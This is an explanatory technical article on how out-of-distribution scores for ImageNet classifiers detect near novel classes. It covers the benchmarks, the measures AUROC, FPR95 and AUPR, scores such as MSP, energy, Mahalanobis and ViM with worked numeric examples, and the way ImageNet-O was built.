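# How well out-of-distribution scores detect images of new classes that resemble the training classes

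## Near novel classes, test sets and measures

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, most commonly the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photographs. A classifier in use will eventually receive an image of something that is not on its list. Researchers call such an image out-of-distribution and try to detect it by computing a score for every image. A low score suggests that the image belongs to none of the training classes, and the system can then decline to answer or pass the image to a person. These scores usually work well on images unlike anything in the training data, but much less well on new classes that resemble the training classes.

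ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) showed the two dinosaurs together when it introduced ImageNet-O, a test set of 2,000 images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. A classifier that receives the T. rex image has no "none of these" option, so it divides 100% probability among the classes it has and picks the most probable one. Triceratops is a likely candidate. For detection, the highest probability matters more than which class receives it. A simple rule can reject the image if that probability is 30%, but at 95% it would accept the T. rex just as it would a good photograph of a triceratops.

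A pencil sketch of a triceratops also differs from the training photographs, but its correct label is still one of the training classes. In the terms of *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), the sketch is a covariate shift and the T-Rex is a semantic shift. Only semantic shifts, which show no object from any training class, count as novel-class images.

### From image to score

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, set out the path from picture to decision. Most of the network acts as a feature extractor f, which turns an image x into a vector of numbers, a = f(x). These numbers are the features; some networks have 2,048 of them. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b:

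z = Wa + b

The result z has one entry per training class. These entries are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, for instance, the probabilities come out at 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

A score S(x) reduces all this to a single number, and the common scores differ mainly in which stage of the classifier they take their input from. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual baseline, is the largest of the final probabilities, 93.6% in the example. The energy score uses the logits. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure distances between features. All of these scores are post-hoc, meaning they need only a trained classifier. By the usual convention, a higher score means the image is more like the training classes.

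Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold τ, accepting the image if S(x) ≥ τ and rejecting it otherwise. Engineers can't know which novel classes will appear, so they set the threshold using only images of the training classes. It is typically set to accept 95% of these images (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*). In one comparison, this setting gave two quite different networks an MSP threshold of 38%, so both accepted any image whose top class had a probability of at least 38% (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

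### Near and far classes

A novel class is near if it resembles training classes in appearance or meaning, and far otherwise. T-Rex is near for a network trained to recognise triceratops. Synthetic blobs of colour, which earlier researchers used as test images, are far from every class in ImageNet. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes near samples as having features close to those of the training set, probably next to its boundary, which is why detectors confuse them with images of the training classes.

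Classes with different meanings can look alike. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree, and the distance between two concepts in the tree is one measure of how close they are in meaning. Yang and colleagues give the example of "basin" and the training class "lakeside", which are technically different classes although many of their pictures are visually indistinguishable. Judging by meaning can also leave it unclear whether a class is new. A network trained to separate dogs from vehicles has arguably learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could be either a new class or an unusual example of an old one.

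Most papers take their near and far labels from a benchmark. In OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used evaluation suite, the near test sets for ImageNet-1K are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far test sets are iNaturalist (photographs of plants), Textures, and OpenImage-O (a general collection). Dai and colleagues still used this division in 2026.

Near and far test sets differ by degree. Yang and colleagues divided their own set of novel images into subsets by distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image. They measured distance using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. Detection improved as the distance grew. Other researchers have responded by adding grades. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorts test sets into near, mid and far by clustering measured distances. It places CIFAR-10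 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, near each other and Textures far from both. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, has near, far, extreme and synthetic grades, but some of its synthetic images, such as pictures with swapped colour channels, are still close to the training classes.

A "far" label can also be wrong for many individual images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports a check on four sets that researchers have long treated as far from ImageNet: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The check used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to measure how similar each image was to its closest match among 25,000 ImageNet images. With the similarity threshold set so that 95% of other ImageNet images passed, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly far images also passed. A score unrelated to image content would pass 95% of them. One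 Places photograph of an igloo was a copy of an ImageNet image.

This result concerns only one crude similarity measure, though, and better scores separate some of the same images from ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the score accepted only about 2% of a sample of the iNaturalist plants. So an image can have a close neighbour in ImageNet by one measure and still be easy to reject by another. "Near" and "far" are useful names for groups of test images, but they don't predict how hard a particular image will be to reject.

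### Three measures of detection

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a random training-class image scores higher than a random novel-class image, with ties counting half. For example, if two training-class images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two novel ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the training-class image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots correct acceptances against false ones as the threshold varies, so AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

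FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of training-class images. It is the share of novel-class images that the system accepts at that threshold, so lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. An FPR95 of 18% on a test set with 2,000 novel-class images means that the system accepts 360 of them. If the test set also has 10,000 training-class images, the system rejects 500 of those, because the threshold is set to reject 5%.

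AUROC and FPR95 can rank scores differently. In the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score on one pretrained transformer, a Swin V2, raised the average AUROC from 86.3% to 88.0%, but also raised the average FPR95 from 51.1% to 62.8%. The Mahalanobis score ordered more pairs of known and novel images correctly, but it put more novel images above the threshold that accepts 95% of images from the training classes. FPR95 is the more relevant measure for someone who has to run a detector at a fixed acceptance rate.

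AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, treats detection as a search. If novel images are the target, precision is the share of rejected images that really are novel, and recall is the share of all novel images that the system rejects. The curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. Its chance level depends on the mixture of images in the test, because random rejections will contain novel images in the same proportion as the whole collection. Hendrycks and colleagues tested ImageNet-O against the validation images of 200 ImageNet classes. At 50 images per class that makes 10,000 familiar images, and the chance level is

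2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

Halving the number of familiar images would raise the chance level to 28.6% without any change in the detector. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the proportion of familiar images.

AUPR figures therefore cannot be compared with AUROC figures. An AUPR of 20% on ImageNet-O is slightly better than guessing, but an AUROC of 20% would be much worse, because the score would rank the novel and familiar images in the wrong order in four pairs out of five.

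Papers also differ in which group they treat as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat novel images as positive and flip the sign of the score so that a high value means "novel", while Yang and colleagues treat training-class images as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC as long as the sign of the score changes with it, but it has a large effect on AUPR. With familiar images as positives, the chance level for AUPR in the ImageNet-O test would be 83.33%. The choice also changes what FPR95 measures. With novel images as positives, it is the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when the system catches 95% of novel ones.

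Some researchers change which images the system should reject. In failure detection, these include training-class images that the classifier gets wrong, as well as images of new classes. Yang and colleagues calculated MSP's AUROC for both tasks using the same novel images, averaged over 13 networks. It was 79.8% for detecting new classes and 86.9% for detecting failures. Using the second figure as a measure of new-class detection would therefore overstate this baseline's performance by about seven points.

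### The test sets

Research on near classes often uses the same five tests. Three of them draw their novel images from ImageNet-21K, the collection of about 21,000 classes that contains ImageNet-1K.

| Training classes | Novel images | Size | Source of the novel images | Share showing a training-class object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 test images, 10 classes | A companion dataset of small photographs | Not measured |
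| 200 classes of ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-O | 2,000 images | ImageNet-21K, keeping images that fooled one network | 20.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard | 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21K, using distances in WordNet | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 5,879 images, 64 classes | Mostly wildlife photographs, plus food, scenes and household objects | None intended; makers checked every image |
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images, 637 classes | ImageNet-21K, with classes selected by hand | Not measured |

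Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated the two percentages from 400 random images per set, leaving out unclear cases, so each figure could be off by four or five percentage points in either direction. They counted objects from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the 20.2% for ImageNet-O applies to classifiers that use all of them. The share may be lower for the original test, which uses 200 classes.

Training-class objects get into these sets in two ways. Sometimes a supposedly new class overlaps with a training class, as "pastry dough" in ImageNet-O does with "dough". In other cases the label is new, but the photograph also shows an object from a training class, such as a plate in a photograph of a table knife.

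Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to address both problems. They inspected each image themselves and read the class definitions strictly. They ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet label includes the plain word "orangutan", even though the Latin name beside it covers only the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal as different from the training class "sea lion", partly because it has no external ears.

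Unlike NINCO, ImageNet-OOD takes all its images from ImageNet-21K. Yang and colleagues argue that novel images from other sources may differ from ImageNet in photographic style, and that a score can respond to the style instead of the new class. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the training classes, which excluded pairs such as violin and viola. The final review of the 31,807 images took six hours, or less than a second per image if one person looked at them all, so it was probably less thorough than NINCO's. They also removed every class of living thing, because WordNet sorts organisms inconsistently, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes are species.

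Test images that contain a training-class object distort results because accepting them is correct but counts as an error. On SSB-hard, a detector that made no mistakes on truly novel images would still have an FPR95 of about 40%, since it would accept 95% of the 41.6% of images that contain a training-class object. The distortion is also greater for stronger models. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, a novel class, with oranges, a training class, in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above the threshold, which counted as an error. An older network, a ResNet-50, wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. Removing such images can also widen the gap between scores. On a cleaned sample of Species, a set of wildlife photographs, a transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with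 MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score.

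## How the scores are calculated and what they can miss

Every score assumes that images of new classes differ from images of the training classes in a particular way, and new classes that resemble the training classes are the most likely to violate that assumption. The assumption varies with the stage of the classifier that the score uses. Some scores use the probabilities, some use the logits, and some use the features. A score called ViM uses both features and logits.

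### Scores from the probabilities and logits

MSP is the largest softmax probability:

S(x) = exp(z_max) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where z_max is the largest logit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline and warned against taking the probability at face value. Softmax uses exponentials, so a small rise in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Detection only requires novel images to get lower values than familiar ones, though, and on this noise MSP still had an AUROC of 90%.

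MSP relies on a classifier spreading its probability over several classes when it sees a novel image. If a T. rex looks a lot like a triceratops and unlike every other training class, the classifier gives triceratops most of the probability, and MSP treats the image as familiar. MSP can also mistake familiar images for novel ones. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) points out that ImageNet-1K has many classes that look alike. A classifier may spread its probability over several of them because the exact class is hard to determine, which lowers its confidence in any one class.

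Their remedy was the maximum logit:

S(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ

The maximum logit doesn't depend on the logits of the other classes, so a familiar image doesn't score lower for also resembling a second class. Detection with this score relies on novel images giving less evidence for their best class than familiar images do. A new species with all the parts that the classifier uses to recognise a training species will have a high maximum logit and be mistaken for a familiar image.

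The energy score adds up the evidence for all the classes:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy with a minus sign in front, so familiar images have low energy. Without the minus sign, more familiar images score higher, as with the other scores.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, two of which look alike. It gives a familiar image the logits (5, 4.5, 0) and a novel image the logits (5, 0, 0). The exponentials for the familiar image are 148.4, 90.0 and 1, which sum to 239.4. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 148.4 / 239.4 = 0.62 and its energy score is log 239.4 = 5.48. For the novel image the sum is 150.4, which gives an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 5.01. MSP wrongly ranks the novel image as more familiar, while the energy score ranks the two correctly, with the familiar image higher. The maximum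 logit is 5 for both images, so it can't separate them.

The reason is an identity that Liu and colleagues derive:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

For the familiar image this gives 5 − 5.48 = −0.48, and exp(−0.48) is 0.62 again. The second logit of 4.5 raises the energy score and lowers the log of MSP by the same amount. Whether that helps detection depends on which image has the high second logit.

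For example, a familiar image that clearly belongs to one class might have the logits (5, 0, 0), and a novel image that resembles all three classes a little might have (4.5, 4.5, 4).

| Pair | Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | (5, 4.5, 0) | 0.62 | 5 | 5.48 |
| 1 | Novel | (5, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 2 | Familiar | (5, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |
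| 2 | Novel | (4.5, 4.5, 4) | 0.38 | 4.5 | 5.46 |

Energy now ranks the pair wrongly, while MSP and maximum logit rank it correctly. In the table, the novel image of pair 1 and the familiar image of pair 2 have the same logits, so any score computed only from logits will be the same for both.

Real images tend to resemble pair 2. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and novel images often have similar average logits, but that the logits of novel images tend to be flatter, with a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. It proposes using the average gap between the largest logit and the rest as a score. In pair 2 this gap is 5 for the familiar image and 0.25 for the novel one, so the score ranks them correctly. In pair 1 it is 2.75 for the familiar image and 5 for the novel one, so the score ranks them in the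 wrong order, as MSP does.

With more classes, a flat set of logits can raise the energy score further. The score lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, log K is 6.9. One logit of 5 and 999 logits of 0 give an energy score of 7.05. Raising the top logit to 6 increases the score to 7.25, but raising all the others to 1 instead increases it to 7.96. The effect is smaller when one logit is far above the rest. With a top logit of 10, the same rise in the other logits adds less than 0.1. A detector that uses the energy score is therefore most likely to accept near images that weakly resemble many training classes.

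Liu and colleagues argue that energy is a better score than MSP because it follows the probability density of the images, meaning how common similar images are in the training data. Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and they show that this tends to raise the energy score of training images. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

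The link to density is not guaranteed, however. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every logit of an image. An image with logits (15, 10, 10) has the same loss as one with (5, 0, 0), although its energy score is 10 points higher. The loss also doesn't include images from classes outside the training set. The house number in the example looks very different from the CIFAR-10 classes, so it gives little reason to expect the same margin for an image of a new class that resembles them.

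### Information lost between features and logits

The logits come from the features through z = Wa + b. Suppose there is a direction v in feature space for which Wv = 0. Then

W(a + v) + b = Wa + b

and moving the features along v changes no logit, however far they move. A network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. MSP, maximum logit and energy are blind to all of them.

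The classifier can ignore these directions because they don't help it choose between its classes. They can still reveal a novel image if the training images have a narrow range of values there and the novel image falls outside it. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that used these directions to alter images until they resembled nothing in the training set, while the classifier's confidence stayed high. That work also proposed a score called NuSA, which measures how much of the feature vector lies in directions that do affect the logits. NuSA alone gave an AUROC of 95.5% on the Textures set.

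Some transformers have fewer features than classes, such as 768 features for 1,000 classes. Their logits may then preserve all the information in the features. Information is still lost when the score reduces the logits to their maximum or to a sum of exponentials, because an unusual combination of logits can have an ordinary maximum and an ordinary sum.

Other directions affect the logits only slightly. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) sorted 512 feature directions by how much the training data vary along them. The Mahalanobis score worked just as well when they left out the nine directions with the most variation. They concluded that directions with little variation contain information that is critical for detection but may be useless for classification.

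### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score works directly on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start by averaging the features of the training images in each class c, which gives a class mean μ_c. They then subtract from every training image its own class mean and calculate one covariance matrix C from all the differences. This matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The score of a new image is

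S(x) = −min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

The factor C⁻¹ divides the squared deviation along each direction by the variance in that direction, so the same deviation counts for more where training images vary little. The original method also adjusted the input image slightly and combined several layers, but researchers now generally use only the last features.

An example with two features shows the effect. Let the class means be (4, 0) and (0, 4), and let the shared variances be 1 for the first feature and 0.04 for the second, with no correlation between them. A novel image has features (4, 0.6) and a familiar image of the first class has (5.5, 0). Both are closest to the first class mean:

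Novel: 0² / 1 + 0.6² / 0.04 = 9

Familiar: 1.5² / 1 + 0² / 0.04 = 2.25

The novel image has the larger squared distance, so the score rejects it first. Plain Euclidean distance puts the two images in the wrong order, giving 0.6 for the novel image and 1.5 for the familiar one. The novel image is closer to the mean, but it differs from the mean in a direction in which members of the class rarely vary.

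Lee and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Multiplying out the squared distance shows how this relates to the classifier:

aᵀC⁻¹a − 2μ_cᵀC⁻¹a + μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it drops out when the classes are compared. The remaining terms are linear in the features, like the logits of a softmax classifier. A Gaussian model with a shared covariance therefore makes the same kind of classification decision as the last layer of the network, but its distance also includes the first term, which doesn't affect classification. In the example, a softmax classifier built from the same means and variances gives both images a probability of almost exactly 100% for the first class, so its output doesn't show the difference between 9 and 2.25.

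Gaussian features lead to a softmax classifier, but a good softmax classifier can have features that are not Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the covariance also differs between classes, and by much more in some networks than in others. The Mahalanobis distance is still usable when the assumptions fail, but it may weight the deviations badly.

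Sharing the covariance can cause the score to miss new classes, particularly those that resemble an unusually uniform training class. Suppose one class has a variance of 0.01 along some direction and another has 0.07, so the shared value is 0.04. A novel image lies 0.3 from the first class's mean along that direction, which is three of that class's standard deviations. The squared distance would be 0.3² / 0.01 = 9 with the class's own variance, but it is only 2.25 with the shared variance.

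Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, address this problem by measuring deviation within each class separately. They choose 16 feature directions that are especially active for the predicted class and measure deviation in them using that class's own covariance. Estimating a separate covariance over all the features would require far more images per class than ImageNet has. Adding this measure to 18 existing scores improved near detection in every combination they tried, so the features contained evidence of novelty that those scores had not used.

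### Subtracting a background Gaussian

The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations over all the features, including the many that look the same in every class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, argue that these common features drown out the informative ones when the novel class is near. They fit a second Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance C₀. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to this background:

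S(x) = −[ min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀC⁻¹(a − μ_c) − (a − μ₀)ᵀC₀⁻¹(a − μ₀) ]

Apart from a factor of two and a constant, this score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the features fit the closest class than they fit the training data as a whole.

For the two-feature example with equally large classes, the background mean is (2, 2). The background variances are 5 and 4.04, with a covariance of −4, because they include the differences between the two class means. The squared distance to the background is 0.85 for the novel image and 3.21 for the familiar one. The relative distances are therefore

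Novel: 9 − 0.85 = 8.2

Familiar: 2.25 − 3.21 = −1.0

The score is minus the relative distance, so the familiar image scores 1.0 and the novel one −8.2. The familiar image still correctly scores higher, and the gap has grown from 6.75 to about 9.1. A negative relative distance means that the image is closer to its class than to the background, with each distance measured on its own scale.

Subtracting the background distance helps much more when there are many features. Ren and colleagues simulated data with 1,024 features, of which only the first separated the classes. On that feature, the two training classes had means of −1 and 1, the novel images were centred on −3 and 3, and the standard deviation was 0.25. A novel image is therefore about eight standard deviations from its nearest class, which adds 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance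 of every image, and this sum varies by about 45 from image to image by chance. That variation makes the difference of 64 unreliable, and the distance to the nearest class alone gave an AUROC of only 83.1%. Subtracting the background distance removes almost all of this sum, including its chance variation, because the class and background Gaussians are nearly identical on those 1,023 features. The resulting relative score separated the simulated images perfectly.

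Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in real features, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images. Along the 120 directions with the greatest variance, the novel images lay further out than the familiar ones, but the two groups differed little along the remaining directions. Subtracting the background reduced the remaining directions' contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%.

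This seems to contradict Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the critical information in directions with little variance. Ren and colleagues note that the earlier work was mainly about far novel images. On their own near test, leaving out the directions with the greatest variance made detection worse. A far image may differ from the training data in almost any respect, including ones the classifier ignores, whereas a near image looks broadly like the training data and differs mostly in the features that distinguish one class from another. If so, the information lost between features and logits matters less for near classes than the results on Textures suggest.

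The relative score can also miss differences in features that have the same distribution in every training class. Add a third feature to the example, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. A novel image at (4, 0, 5) is five standard deviations from the mean on this feature and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25. Its squared distance to the background is 25.99, so its relative distance is −0.99. An image exactly at the class mean, (4, 0, 0), also has a relative distance of −0.99, because the subtraction cancels the third feature's contribution. A near class could therefore go undetected if it differs from the training classes only in a trait they all share, such as lacking a body covering that the near class has.

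### Distances to neighbours and angles to class means

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) avoids the Gaussian assumption by comparing an image with individual training images. Sun and colleagues first scale every feature vector to length one, u = a / ‖a‖. They then calculate the distance from the new image to each training image and sort the distances from small to large. The score is minus the k-th distance:

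S(x) = −‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

where u₍ₖ₎ belongs to the k-th closest training image. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The search therefore finds the training images whose features point in the most similar direction.

The value of k sets the size of the neighbourhood used for the score. In the ImageNet tests by Sun and colleagues, the best k was 1,000 when they searched the whole training set and 10 when they searched a random 1% of it. Both values are close to the number of images per class in the set searched. When k is this large, one or two training images that happen to look like a novel image can't make it seem familiar.

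The k-th distance also gives an estimate of density. If k of the n training images lie within a small ball around a point, the density there is about k / n divided by the volume of the ball, so a smaller ball means a higher density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the distance is equivalent to the best possible decision based on this estimate, provided that novel images are spread evenly over the regions where training images are rare. Near novel classes don't meet this condition, because their features are concentrated close to those of particular training classes. They may even lie among them, in which case the k-th distance is as short as for a familiar image. The proof therefore supports the score for far images but doesn't cover near ones, which are harder to detect. The score can also mistake familiar images from a varied class for novel ones, since their neighbours may be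 far away.

A simpler score compares the direction of the features with the class means:

S(x) = max_c aᵀμ_c / (‖a‖ ‖μ_c‖)

The cosine score is the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the closest class mean, and it equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. An older score called SHE, which *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists among the feature-based methods, also measures the similarity between an image's features and the class centres. The cosine score requires one vector per class instead of the whole training set. It relies on the assumptions that the length of the features does not indicate novelty and that an angle of a given size is equally suspicious in every direction.

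The table extends the example to show how the feature scores differ. It compares the familiar image with three novel ones, all closest to the class with mean (4, 0, 0).

| Image | Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Cosine to class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (5.5, 0, 0) | 2.25 | −0.96 | 1.00 |
| Novel | (4, 0.6, 0) | 9 | 8.15 | 0.99 |
| Novel | (4, 0, 5) | 25 | −0.99 | 0.62 |
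| Novel | (8, 0, 0) | 16 | −0.53 | 1.00 |

For familiar images, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages about 3 and the relative distance about 0. The relative score therefore detects (4, 0.6, 0) but accepts the other two novel images. The cosine score detects (4, 0, 5) easily, separates (4, 0.6, 0) by a narrow margin and can't detect (8, 0, 0), whose features are twice the class mean. The Mahalanobis score detects all three, but only because there are so few features. With another thousand features that look the same in every class, chance variation of about 45 would make a distance of 9 undetectable. MSP would give all four images almost 100%.

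### ViM

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the energy score with information from outside the logits. Wang and colleagues first move the origin of the feature space to a point o, chosen so that the bias b drops out of the formula for the logits. They then find the D directions along which the shifted training features are largest and call the space they span the principal space. They set D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for smaller ones. The residual r is the length of the part of a − o that lies outside the principal space:

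r = ‖(a − o) − projection of (a − o) onto the principal space‖

Next they turn the residual into a virtual logit, z₀ = αr, as if the classifier had an extra class for novel images. The constant α is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual. This puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones; without it, softmax could make the residual either negligible or overwhelming. Finally, they add the virtual logit to the others and calculate its softmax probability:

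p₀ = exp(αr) / [ Σₖ exp(zₖ) + exp(αr) ]

A high p₀ means that the image is probably novel. Taking the logarithm of p₀ / (1 − p₀) doesn't change the order of the images and gives

αr − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score. With the sign reversed, so that higher means more familiar, ViM is

S(x) = energy score − αr

The residual can separate images that the logits can't tell apart. Suppose a familiar and a novel image both have the logits (5, 0, 0), as in the earlier table. Suppose also that training images have an average maximum logit of 5 and an average residual of 2.5, so α = 5 / 2.5 = 2. If the familiar image has a residual of 1 and the novel one a residual of 3, their ViM scores are 5.01 − 2 = 3.01 and 5.01 − 6 = −0.99. The virtual class gets a probability of 5% for the familiar image and 73% for the novel one.

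ViM relies on novel images either having weak logits or lying outside the main directions of the training data. But it computes the residual from one principal space for all classes, so the residual does not account for individual classes. A novel image whose features mix two class means may lie entirely within that space. Its residual is then close to zero, and ViM reduces to the energy score, which tends to accept images that resemble several classes.

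Wang and colleagues observed something similar on the iNaturalist plants. In one network, the average residual was 4.65 for these images, 5.16 for ImageNet-O and 8.16 for Textures. ViM's advantage over other scores disappeared on the plants, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the small residuals were the cause.

### New classes with the same features as old ones

All of these scores are calculated from the same feature vector. If an image of a new class and one of a training class have identical features, they also have identical logits and identical distances to every class mean and training image, so no formula or combination of formulas using those features could tell them apart.

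Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this should be expected of a network trained only to separate its own classes. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn anything else about them, and it may classify an airplane as a cat with high confidence if the airplane has whatever feature the network uses to tell the two apart. They showed this with a small network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. The network could recognise cats by features that trucks and airplanes lack, but dogs have many of those features too. When dogs were the novel class, their features largely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing.

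Li and colleagues regard the error as irreducible, which is true for a fixed set of features. But a network trained on three very different classes is an extreme case. A network trained to distinguish many breeds of dog has to learn finer features, and some of these may also separate an unfamiliar animal from the training breeds. Li and colleagues accept that training on more classes usually helps.

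Their other objection is that a score's weight for each direction has to be set before anyone knows what the novel class will be, which is a problem even when the features contain the difference. The Mahalanobis score sets the weights by the variation within classes, the relative score gives less weight to directions that all classes share, and ViM gives extra weight to whatever lies outside the principal space. Each choice suits only some novel classes, and nobody can tell from the training images alone which will suit the next one.

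## ImageNet-O: images selected because they fooled one network

ImageNet-O was the first set of novel-class images made for ImageNet classifiers. It contains only images to which one particular network mistakenly gave high confidence, so a poor result on ImageNet-O means something different for that network than for any other.

### Selecting the images

Hendrycks and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K and removed every image that belonged to an ImageNet-1K class. They chose ImageNet-21K because it was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, which avoids differences in photographic style. They ran the remaining images through a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and kept those with a high MSP. Graduate students then chose clear images by hand. Basart, one of the makers, writes in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that they wanted a single, recognisable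 object in each picture. The students memorised the list of classes so they would notice images belonging to more than one. A detector must tell the resulting 2,000 novel images apart from photographs of 200 ImageNet-1K classes that cover most of that dataset's broad categories.

ImageNet-O contains images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to training classes, whether or not their true classes are close in meaning to a training class. The novel class T. rex is close to the training class triceratops, but the set also includes verdigris (the green film on old copper) and the photosphere of the sun.

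The filter guarantees a poor result for MSP on the network used for filtering. Suppose the filter keeps only novel images whose MSP is above that of the median familiar image. Each remaining novel image then scores higher than at least half of the familiar images, so the AUROC can't exceed 50%, even if MSP ranks 90% of pairs correctly on unfiltered images.

Because ImageNet-O includes only images that fooled a ResNet-50, it can't show how often novel images fool that network. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images. If the network were highly confident about only 1% of those outside ImageNet-1K, that would still have left more than 100,000 candidates for ImageNet-O.

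The informative results come from networks that played no part in the selection. Some of the ResNet-50's mistakes may be peculiar to its weights, which depend on a random starting point. Another network would detect many of those images, as it would with other novel images. Other mistakes may come from tendencies that most networks learn from ImageNet-1K. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several such tendencies, using a companion set of hard images of known classes, and suggest that some of them also explain the errors on ImageNet-O. For example, networks labeled bicycles and circles as tricycles, and mistook thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders.

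### The original results

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the AUPR of MSP for many networks, against a chance level of 16.67%.

| Network | Training data | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K | 15.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-1K | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 21.86% |
| Res2Net-152 | ImageNet-1K | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | ImageNet-1K | 24.8% |

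The first ResNet-50 in the table is a new copy trained from scratch, so it has the design of the filter network but not its weights. It still scored at about chance, which means that the retrained network makes many of the same mistakes. ResNet-18 and the much older AlexNet did slightly worse, with AlexNet at 15.4%, although nobody had selected images to fool either of them.

Larger and newer designs did better. ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, Res2Net-152 has redesigned internal blocks, and DeiT-base is a vision transformer. Even the transformer's AUPR was only eight points above chance, and a perfect score is 100%. With 2,000 novel and 10,000 familiar images, the lowest possible AUPR is about 8.8%, which a detector would get by ranking every pair in the wrong order. A score of 16.2% is therefore much closer to chance than to the minimum.

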